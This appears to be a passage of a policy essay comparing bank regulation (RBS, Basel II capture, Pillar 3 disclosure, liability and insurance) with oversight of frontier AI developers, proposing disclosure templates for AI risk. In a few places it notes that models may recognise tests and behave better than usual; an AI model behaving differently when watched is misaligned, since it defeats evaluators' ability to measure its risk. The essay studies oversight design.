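Shareholders lose first, but limited liability caps their loss at what they invested, so they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts.

This protection can make a bad bet attractive. Suppose a bank with 8 million in capital can make loans that have equal chances of gaining 12 million and losing 20 million. On average, the loans lose 4 million. But the owners either gain 12 million or lose 8 million, for an average gain of 2 million. If the loans fail, the people who lent the bank money lose the other 12 million.

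Lenders who might bear the loss would normally charge a risky bank more interest or take their money elsewhere. Deposit insurance removes much of that pressure, because insured depositors get their money back whatever the bank does. Those who lend the bank larger sums also worry less if they expect the government to rescue it. Managers may have even less to fear than owners, because they can often keep a bonus earned on this year's profits when the loans fail three years later.

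### The Royal Bank of Scotland

In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) made a pre-tax profit of £9.9 billion and led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The next year it lost £40.7 billion before tax, according to *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an inquiry by the Financial Services Authority, Britain's bank supervisor at the time. The loss after tax was £34.4 billion, of which ordinary shareholders bore £24.1 billion and minority owners of ABN AMRO bore most of the rest.

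The owners therefore lost heavily, but so did the public. The government put £45.5 billion into RBS and at one point owned 84.4% of it. By the time it sold its last shares in May 2025, it had recovered about £35 billion, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. It therefore lost about £10.5 billion, before counting interest. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) considered the rescue a smaller cost than the recession, in which RBS's failure played a significant part.

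RBS's chief executive, Fred Goodwin, received about £4.2 million for 2007, including a bonus of about £2.9 million. The bank failed in October 2008. Goodwin lost money on his RBS shares, but he had received the bonus before the risks RBS carried in 2007 turned into losses. The FSA also asked whether high pay had discouraged the executives who reported to him from challenging him. If so, high pay made errors harder to discover as well as less painful for the people who made them.

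RBS is better evidence about who bears losses than about risk models. About £32.6 billion of the 2008 loss came from writing down goodwill and other intangible assets, largely the price RBS had paid for other companies. Losses on credit trading, which a risk model should help to foresee, were £12.2 billion. RBS had very little capital to absorb either kind of loss. The FSA estimated that RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of risk-weighted assets under the Basel III definition, whereas Basel III would require a similar bank to hold at least 9.5% in normal conditions.

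### What a developer's owners can lose

If p is the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, V the value of the company and H the harm, then

owners' expected loss = p × the smaller of V and H.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.4 trillion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If a company worth that much caused $10 trillion of harm, its owners could lose at most 14% of that amount. The table assumes that p is 0.1%. Its last column multiplies the owners' loss by an invented 30% chance that victims can prove the model caused the harm.

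| Harm | Expected harm | Owners' expected loss if victims can prove causation | Owners' expected loss with a 30% chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $300 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.4 billion | $420 million |

Victims could find it very hard to prove that a particular developer's model caused their losses, because a criminal might combine its answers with textbooks and advice from other people, or use several companies' models. If victims cannot prove this, the developer's owners may pay nothing.

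Owners can also lose without a court case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This gives owners a reason to fear accidents, but a careful developer would also suffer for a careless rival's accident, so it has less incentive to take care than it would under liability.

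Even if the owners lost the full $1.4 trillion in market value, victims could not collect it, because that value consists mostly of expected future profits, which might disappear in the same disaster. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected about $79 billion from the share sale. Together, these sums would cover about 2% of $10 trillion in harm. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, so its suppliers might claim some of the same money.

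Anthropic's managers have much more at stake than a bank executive with a bonus. Amodei and six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)). This gives them reason to avoid a disaster, but also to take risks that could raise the company's value. Outside shareholders have limited power to restrain them, because the founders share a special vote that carries 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares in the offering for roughly $2 billion, a tiny part of the company. Later sales could be much larger, and sellers keep the money if the share price collapses afterwards.

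### Releasing before a rival

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall by $20 billion, but the owners' expected loss would fall by only $2.8 billion. The owners would do better to release the model immediately if a rival used those three months to take business worth $5 billion, but to wait if the rival also waited and the delay cost only $1 billion.

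The outcome changes again if victims have only a 30% chance of proving causation. Testing then saves the owners $840 million, so they would release the model even if the rival waited. An agreement between developers to slow down together would lower the cost of waiting, but might not be enough if their owners expected to escape most of the liability.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. Its finances add to the pressure, because slower growth could leave it short of cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many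 of its computing costs are fixed while its revenue depends largely on use.

### When the owners are among the victims

The formula counts only the owners' stake in the developer. Most owners also have other assets, and all of them could die in a bad enough catastrophe. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25% (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A year later, one of Anthropic's researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. People who believe such figures have a much stronger reason to avoid a mistake than any fine could give them.

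Fear of a dangerous model gives people at every developer a reason to be careful, so a regulator cannot use it to tell which companies are careful. That fear also depends on the risk estimate the regulator wants to check, because a manager who wrongly believes a model is harmless will not be afraid of it.

Fear of extinction can even lead a developer to go ahead with a model that adds to the risk. Suppose rivals' models carry a 5% risk of extinction and one more developer would add half a percentage point. Managers who cared only about survival would hold back if they could not influence the rivals, but they would continue if they believed that staying at the frontier would let them reduce the rivals' risk by a full percentage point. Their decision would then depend on an estimate of their own influence, which they have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

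### Making developers pay

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm caused by its model even if nobody could prove the developer had been careless. Courts would not have to decide how much testing was enough, which is an advantage because the field has few agreed standards. Developers would also have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. But victims would still have to prove causation, and the developer's owners could not lose more than the company was worth. Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market, because the developer would pay for the harm while customers and the public received much of the benefit.

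A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). An earlier case suggests that a settlement can be much smaller than the largest possible claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of illegally copying their books. Mint reports that the damages sought could have reached trillions of dollars, while the settlement was less than 1% of the company's value.

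Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of harms too large for them to compensate later. Suppose a near miss does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. A developer worth $1.4 trillion would have left $8.6 trillion of that larger loss uncovered. The expected uncovered loss is therefore $860 million, which a court could add to the $10 million in compensation while the developer can still pay.

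Like a fee for catastrophic risk, the penalty depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can verify. If that probability was one in a million, the extra damages would be $8.6 million. In the United States, the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, which would normally keep the penalty in this example below $100 million. Heavy penalties would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, which regulators need to know about to test risk estimates.

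### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could help a developer pay its victims, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it assessed the risk. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which gives the buyer something close to an audit.

The available insurance is far too small for a catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists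 93 pages of risks*). It also warns there of "potentially significant uninsured losses" (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

Ordinary insurance works because most customers do not have accidents at the same time, but one faulty AI model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. A manager at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

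Insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI from the general policies of businesses that use it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*).
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury, so physical harm remains covered (aicentral, in *The coverage gap*).

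By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and few policies yet contained one. AIG, for example, had asked for permission but said it had no immediate plans to use it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk still falls under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Some of the new policies written specifically for AI exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

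Requiring developers to buy insurance would not create the missing capacity. If the law required only $1 billion of cover, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it would have no financial reason to study what separates them. The government could cover losses above the limit, as some in the industry have suggested, but it would have the same problem as with deposit insurance. It would be subsidizing riskier developers unless it charged them more, and it would need a reliable risk estimate to set the charge.

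Insurers also depend on what developers tell them. Underwriters now ask for model cards and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), so an insurer may base its price on the self-assessment it is supposed to check. If the developer gave false information, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. That gives developers a reason to be truthful, but it could leave victims unpaid. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internally reported safety problem to deny executives cover against personal liability. Executives might then act on such problems sooner, or discourage staff from reporting them.

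### Pay and personal accountability

The FSA reached a settlement with the former head of RBS's investment bank, but found no other case against the bank's managers that it had a reasonable chance of winning. British rules did not make managers liable just because their bank had failed. The FSA would have had to show incompetence, dishonesty or a lack of integrity. A bad commercial judgement was not enough unless the process behind it was clearly deficient or the judgement itself was clearly unreasonable.

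The information that ABN AMRO gave RBS in April 2007, before RBS bought it, filled two folders and a CD. The FSA's lawyers still saw almost no chance of winning a case over the purchase, because no standard defined an adequate investigation and RBS had done about as much as other companies did in hostile takeovers. An AI executive could use a similar defence. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Without an agreed standard for testing, a regulator would struggle to show that such a call was unreasonable.

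The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, described two penalties that would not require proof of fault. Regulators could automatically ban a failed bank's directors from senior jobs in finance unless they showed that they had tried to prevent the failure. They could also make banks defer much of their executives' pay and cancel it if the bank failed. He did not clearly prefer either, because he thought strict personal liability could be unjust and drive good people away from banking, while automatic penalties might be too weak to change behaviour much.

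At a frontier developer, deferred bonuses would matter little to founders with billions of dollars in shares. A stronger rule would stop executives from selling most of their shares for several years after a major release, and cancel some of those shares after a specified event, such as the concealment of a test result. Cancelling shares only if the company failed would miss many cases, because a developer can do great harm to others and remain valuable.

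Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a bank's work. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts properly.

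Abarca's case resembles the release of an AI model without enough testing. A similar regime could name the executives responsible for release decisions, the security of model weights and the monitoring of internal agents. Each would have a personal reason to demand evidence and keep a record of it. But a fine like his would not deter a wealthy founder, so regulators would also need the power to ban people from such jobs. They would have to name the people who actually make the decisions, or a junior executive could take the blame for a choice the founders made. They would also need minimum standards for testing and security, or nobody could say which steps were reasonable.

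### Where outside checks matter most

The German banks studied by Behn and colleagues understated the risk of their loans even though the banks bore the first losses. The owners of an AI developer would bear a smaller share of the losses from a very large catastrophe, so regulators have less reason to trust the developer's estimate of that risk without an outside check.

Loan defaults revealed the banks' errors, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the comparison with banks does not measure how biased developers are. Developers might be more biased than banks because they can pass on more of the loss, or less biased because their managers fear for their own lives.

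The risk of losing money also gives a developer's owners more reason to prevent some harms than others. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can usually trace the damage to the developer, and the developer can afford to pay for it. Regulators can leave more of these cases to courts and insurers. Their examiners should concentrate on harms too large for the developer to pay for, and on smaller harms that victims could probably never trace to the developer.

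## Publishing risk assessments: Pillar 3 and market discipline

Investors can penalize a firm before anything goes wrong, by selling its shares or charging it more interest when they learn that it is taking bigger risks. Courts and insurers mostly make a firm pay afterwards. Economists call this pressure from investors market discipline. Regulators hoped to strengthen it with Pillar 3, the part of the Basel rules that makes banks disclose their risks and capital in set formats.

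### What banks have to publish

Under the Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements*, a bank publishes its Pillar 3 report together with its financial accounts and keeps earlier reports on its website. Some tables appear quarterly, others every six months or annually. A senior officer must confirm in writing that the bank prepared the report under the controls its board had agreed.

Many of the tables are fixed templates. A bank may leave out a row that does not apply to it, but it may not renumber the others, so an analyst can find an item under the same row number at every bank. The bank must also explain significant changes since its last report.

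One fixed template, set out in the Basel Committee's *Comparison of modelled and standardised RWA*, compares a bank's risk-weighted assets with what they would be if it had no internal models. Every bank that uses such models must publish it each quarter. The row for credit risk might look like this, with invented figures:

| Column | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| (a) Loans under approved models | 60 billion |
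| (b) Loans under the standardised approach | 20 billion |
| (c) Actual total, a + b | 80 billion |
| (d) Total if every loan were under the standardised approach | 120 billion |

The bank's models reduce its total by a third. The 20 billion in column (b) is the same either way, so the modelled loans count for 60 billion instead of 100 billion. If credit risk were the bank's only risk, the 72.5% output floor would raise its total from 80 to 87 billion. A companion table, published every six months, splits the comparison by type of borrower, so a reader can see whether the gap comes mainly from mortgages or from loans to companies.

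The gap could mean that the bank has unusually safe borrowers or that it underestimates their risk. The bank has to explain the main causes, and readers can check its explanation against the Basel Committee's CR9 template, in which banks backtest their probabilities of default (PDs) for each portfolio against actual defaults. Suppose the bank's average PD for companies is 1%. If about 1% of them have defaulted in each of the past five years, safe borrowers are a plausible explanation, but if 2% have, the bank has probably been too optimistic.

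### From a published table to a safer bank

Pillar 3 makes a bank safer only if five things happen:

1. Investors read the report.
2. They understand it well enough to tell a risky bank from a safe one.
3. They would lose money if the bank failed.
4. They sell their shares or bonds, or demand a higher return.
5. Managers respond by taking less risk.

Before the financial crisis, investors could not easily compare banks. Basel II specified what banks had to disclose but left most of the presentation to them, so two banks might describe the same risk in different categories. In 2015 the Basel Committee concluded that Pillar 3 had failed to reveal banks' main risks early or to let investors compare their capital. But the crisis was not much of a test of Pillar 3, because Basel II took effect in Europe only in 2007 and 2008 and investors had few Pillar 3 reports to read before the crisis. The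 Committee introduced fixed templates that year. Its 2018 updated framework, *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements*, includes the comparison of modelled and standardised figures.

There is better evidence that investors react when they expect to lose money. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu studied the interest that American banks paid between 1983 and 1991 on bonds that are repaid only after a bank's other debts. In the mid-1980s, when investors expected the government to protect them, the rates hardly reflected how risky each bank was. By the end of the period, investors had more reason to expect losses, and riskier banks paid higher rates.

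The evidence that managers then take less risk is limited. In 2002, Robert Bliss and Mark Flannery examined whether American banks changed their behavior after their share and bond prices moved. They found no strong evidence that investors regularly influenced managers.

Investors and depositors may also react too late. Silicon Valley Bank's year-end accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of bond losses that it had not yet had to deduct from its capital of about $16 billion. It had published a similar figure in autumn 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The information had been public for months, but it led to a sudden run instead of steady pressure to take less risk.

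### Who could act on an AI developer's report

Google, Meta and Anthropic all have listed shares, so a bad risk report could in principle lower their share prices. Investors are not the only readers of these reports, and different groups of readers have different reasons to care about them.

| Reader | What they could lose | How they could respond | Whether harm to outsiders counts for them |
|---|---|---|---|
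| Business customers | Reliable service, their own data | Switch to another developer | Very little |
| Investors | The value of their shares | Sell, or press managers to change course | Only as far as it lowers the value of what they own |
| Insurers | Claims up to the policy limit | Charge more, refuse cover, demand safeguards | Only up to the limit |
| Staff | Jobs, shares, their own safety | Object, resign, report concerns | Often, from conscience or fear |
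| Rival developers | Sales, the industry's reputation | Copy the safeguards, or speed up their own work | Only if it leads to rules or a backlash |
| Independent researchers | Reputation, access to models | Repeat the tests, publish criticism | Yes, often as their main concern |
| Regulators | Public trust | Investigate, and order changes where the law allows | Yes, as part of their job |

The readers with the most money at stake have little financial reason to consider harm to outsiders. If a report raised investors' estimate of the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the owners of a $1.4 trillion company would expect to lose only another 0.1% of its value, less than its shares may move on an ordinary day.

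Large funds have a broader interest, because a catastrophe would damage most of what they own. But if a pension fund has $500 billion in assets, including $5 billion in the developer, selling its shares in the developer protects only the $5 billion. The fund would do better to press the developer to be careful, though at Anthropic the founders can outvote it on ordinary matters.

An alarming risk report may even raise a developer's share price. A bank does not gain from news that its borrowers are more likely to default, but a developer that reports its model is dangerously good at cyberattacks is also reporting that the model is good at finding software flaws, which customers will pay for. Investors may care more about future sales than about the danger. Market discipline would then reward the developer for the capability and penalize it only for the cost of safeguards.

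### What the public sees and what only officials see

The three sets of rules that Kwon and Casper compared, and the FRONTIER bill in the US House of Representatives, differ in what information goes to the public and what goes to the authorities.

| Rules | Published | Sent to an authority in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce the risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
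| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety framework; a report on each new model; a redacted compliance audit | Complete copies of redacted model reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally quarterly; incidents within 72 hours |

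None of these rules gives the public regular information about the risks of models that a developer uses only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that in Europe even officials mostly have to rely on the developer's general framework for such models. Market discipline can therefore do little about internal use.

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let a developer redact its public reports, but require it to say what kind of information it removed and why. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the redacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would make it send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could see whether a redaction protects the public or only spares the company embarrassment. The Act would also let a developer postpone publication if it supplied a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, but the Under Secretary would still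 get the report immediately.

The bill would also fine a developer up to $1 million a day for knowingly giving a false impression in a model report. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly underestimated its risk would normally not be fined. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish model reports, while the framework and audit duties would start with large developers.

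Model reports would have to be machine-readable, which would make their information easier to collect but not necessarily easier to compare. If one developer reports the share of attacks that succeeded and another reports the hours a successful attack took, software can read both figures but cannot rank them. The bill would let the Under Secretary prescribe formats, who could then require fixed templates without another law. Congress may still change these provisions. Ted Lieu, a Democratic leader in the House, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

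### What readers can compare now

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how far current practice is from Pillar 3. Its ratings have no numbers, so when the misalignment rating rose to "low", readers could not tell whether the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold, or whether another company's "low" meant the same thing.

Changes in the thresholds make comparison over time even harder. When a developer redefines a threshold between reports, as Anthropic has done, readers need to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. Pillar 3 requires banks to highlight and explain changes to their disclosures, but a bank reporting a measure for the first time usually does not have to give the previous year's figure.

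The system cards contain more numbers. Readers can compare some of them across models, such as the sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but they also need the accompanying warnings about models that treat a task as a possible test.

METR has the right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, a check that most banks' reports lack. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers could infer very little from its silence.

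Anthropic has proposed that the law require regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. Such a review would help readers who cannot judge the evidence themselves, much as a credit rating helps bond investors. Anthropic also accepts that transparency alone is no longer enough.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some details would help people do harm. If a report explained how a model got a novice past a difficult step in making a weapon, it would help other novices do the same. The developer can leave out the step and still publish how many novices succeeded. Exact figures may occasionally be risky too, for instance if a thief could use them to learn which alarms usually fail. The developer could then publish a range and give the regulator the exact figure.

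Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised this objection to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. His concern is reasonable for training methods and model design, but much weaker for test scores. Pillar 3 has a workable compromise, which lets a bank withhold a confidential item in exceptional cases if it publishes more general information on the same subject and explains what is missing.

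Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, because the next model may learn the answers in training, or may recognise the test and behave better than usual. The developer should keep the questions secret and publish the score, the number of questions and who wrote them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the questions. An outside tester with the file could later confirm that the developer had given two models the same test.

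### A one-page template

A Pillar 3 table for AI could fit on one page for each type of risk. The example below covers biological weapons and uses invented figures.

| Row | April model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | 20% of novices complete a set task with the model's help (2% do so without it) | Unchanged |
| 2. Result with filters off | 18 of 200 novices (9%) | 32 of 200 novices (16%) |
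| 3. 95% confidence range | 6–14% | 12–22% |
| 4. Outside testing | 120 hours, filters off | 40 hours, filters off |
| 5. Forecast for the next model | 8–12% | 18–25% |
| 6. Overrides since the last report | None | One: release before outside testers had finished |
| 7. Information withheld | Laboratory steps | Laboratory steps |

A reader doesn't need to know any biology to see several reasons for concern. The October result is below the threshold, but its confidence range extends above it. The result is also worse than the developer predicted in April. Outside testing has fallen by two-thirds, and managers released the model before that testing was complete.

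To compare developers, a regulator would have to define the task, recruit similar novices for every test and set fixed row numbers. For misalignment, the page would list the number of test runs instead of the number of novices, and add the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested. A developer that changed a threshold would report results against both the old and new thresholds for at least one reporting period.

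The template would also need updating as new dangers emerge. Mehta, who models his own reporting format on Pillar 3, proposes a review at least once a year and a faster procedure for urgent additions. He wants to standardise what developers report without dictating how they manage risk.

Developers could still game the page by forecasting wide ranges. A forecast of 0–100% is never wrong, so anyone scoring forecasts would have to penalize such ranges. Examiners would still need the internal records to check the row on overrides.

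Even if no investor read the page, a regulator could use it to decide which findings to check first, and researchers could record whose forecasts come true. A court could later see what the developer knew when it released the model. But publishing the October column would not in itself penalize the developer, and a developer that reported honestly might attract more criticism than one that designed an easier test. The law would have to impose the consequence that the market does not, for example by requiring stricter safeguards whenever the confidence range reaches the threshold, until further outside tests bring the range back below it.

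## The influence of large firms on the rules that bind them

If investors will not penalize a developer for taking risks, the law has to. But the firms with the most to lose from a strict law also know the most about its subject, so lawmakers and regulators depend on their advice. Capture is the tendency of a regulator or rule-maker to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

### Advice and capture

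Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, favours Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition of regulatory capture, in which an industry's own actions repeatedly shift rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Under this definition, a regulator is not captured merely because it writes a bad rule out of ignorance or asks a bank about a new derivative that perhaps nobody else can explain.

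Capture can make rules too strict as well as too lenient, because established firms may welcome costs that keep out new rivals.

Large firms' influence on regulation is hardest to recognise when the regulator sincerely agrees with the firm. *The Political Economy of Basle II* (2024) describes how bankers' superior expertise wins regulators over, and calls the result "a capture of minds". It suggests treating a mismatch between what the rules regulate and the market failures they should address as a warning sign. AI laws that require close scrutiny of public releases but only loose scrutiny of internal use have such a mismatch. That is a reason to ask who argued for the looser scrutiny, though lawmakers may simply have noticed the public products first.

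### How Basel II came to rest on banks' own estimates

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large international banks, opposed the Basel Committee's 1993 plan for fixed market-risk categories. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) reports that in March 1995 the Committee's chairman and the IIF's managing director agreed to hold confidential talks between supervisors and banks. In April the Committee accepted banks' own models, although in its test the models had produced widely differing capital figures for the same trading book.

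From November 1997 the IIF asked for the same treatment of loans. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists pointed to "significant hurdles" because outsiders could not see how banks' rating systems worked, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee discussed the idea in a few paragraphs of its first consultation paper, in 1999, and promised there that the new accord would at least maintain the overall level of capital.

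The IIF published a report defending banks' models in February 2000 and lobbied the Committee in private. Lall writes that every member of the Committee had accepted the IIF's position by the middle of that year. The second consultation paper, in 2001, set out the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in detail.

Most small banks learned of the plan only then. A community bankers' representative told Lall that the modelling approach was "already set in stone". America's Community Bankers, a trade group, warned that small banks could not afford the systems they would need to qualify. The central banks of India and China objected that the rules suited large banks in rich countries. The Committee made only minor changes to the credit-risk rules before publishing the accord in 2004.

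The Basel Committee's impact studies, in which banks calculated their capital requirements under the new rules, showed that banks using internal models would benefit. In the American study, large banks' minimum capital fell by an average of 15.5%. In an international study published in 2006, it fell by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced internal ratings-based (IRB) approach and rose by 1.7% for those on the standardised approach. The Committee had added 6% to IRB risk-weighted assets to help keep total capital up.

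Banks won larger reductions on securitisations. The Committee had proposed a risk weight of 20% for the highest-rated ones, but after industry complaints it cut the weight to 7% for IRB banks and left it at 20% for other banks. For a holding of 100 million, an IRB bank then needed 560,000 in capital and a small competitor needed 1.6 million.

### Who could afford the models

Building a model costs a small bank more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one. Suppose models cut a bank's risk-weighted assets by 20%, cost 10 million a year to run, and free capital that costs 5 percentage points more than borrowed money. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank with 100 billion in such assets would free 1.6 billion of capital and save 80 million a year. A bank with 1 billion would save 800,000 a year, far less than the models cost to run.

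In Germany, only the larger banks adopted the IRB approach. Behn, Haselmann and Vig report in a summary for the Cato Institute that these banks' capital charges fell and that their lending grew by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the standardised approach. The reform thus helped larger banks grow, even though their failure would do the most damage.

That outcome could have arisen without regulatory capture. A rule that measured risk accurately would also lower the capital requirement for a large bank with sound borrowers, and any demanding approval process favours firms that can spread its cost. The case for capture therefore depends on how the Committee reached its decision.

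### How much the large banks controlled

Lall argues that large banks secured the rules they wanted because they reached the negotiations first. They learned of the Basel Committee's plans through personal contacts. By the time small banks arrived, decisions had become harder to reverse because banks and regulators had invested in them. The Committee also met in private, and legislatures could not effectively examine such technical rules.

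In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) used archives and interviews with participants to study the same negotiations. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that this access did not always give them influence, and that their influence sometimes made rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compares lobbying campaigns in five countries. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and no single condition was enough for success.

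Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measures influence. Lall follows a few provisions worth a great deal of money. Goldbach counted the proposals of nine groups of actors and found that international banks got 17 into Basel II and lost 26, while the Committee got 28 and lost 17. Those figures support Young, but they give a minor definition the same weight as the IRB approach, which alone may have gained the banks more than they lost from all 26 defeats. A better test would weight each decision by the capital it saved.

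The Committee was sceptical of internal models, the IIF lobbied for them, and the Committee then changed its mind. This sequence supports Lall's account, but regulators also had their own reason to replace Basel I, which rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers within each category. The Committee published no record of its meetings, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the regulators' own concerns.

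Lall's claim about latecomers is weaker, because US regulators postponed Basel II by a year and limited how quickly capital could fall after the American impact study. Goldbach explains that domestic groups can still succeed late if they raise enough alarm at home, because the Basel Committee's decisions must be unanimous.

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses evidence that neither Lall nor Young used. It compares national regulators' negotiating positions, many of them leaked to Risk.net, with the positions of those countries' banks. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest bank opposed it. Small banks' views made no difference, even where small banks together had a bigger share of the market, which counts against the idea that regulators were protecting their national economies. The effect was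 strongest among regulators who had previously worked at large banks.

Speeches followed a similar pattern. In October 2015 the Bundesbank's head of bank supervision called output floors "a reasonable approach", but a year later he wanted the negotiators to reject them.

The Committee diluted or substantially delayed 11 of the 30 proposals that Haselmann and colleagues examined, so most survived. Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other motive regulators may have had. Their results support Lall's account of whose interests regulators followed and Young's account of how often this changed the rules.

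### Who wants which AI rules

AI companies are now trying to influence laws that would decide how far officials rely on their assessments.

| Proposal | What AI companies have done | Who pays for outside checks | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic wrote it and took it to lawmakers | Developers may pay evaluators | Developers of frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI supports parts of it | Developers hire licensed assessors | The largest developers, for audits |
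| Standards body modelled on FINRA | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it | Mostly the industry | Models above a threshold the body sets |

OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September. This was the first time it had backed a federal duty to submit to outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support was for "parts of" the bill, which leaves it free to oppose the rest. The trade group NetChoice had already objected to the audit rules in an earlier draft. Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside verification and auditing of AI.

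Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, including California's, CNA reports. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong. Critics say it isn't, partly because officials could halt a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that evaluators paid by developers have a conflict of interest. Anthropic replied that it had been advocating these policies since June and called them "sensible".

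### The charge of shutting out rivals

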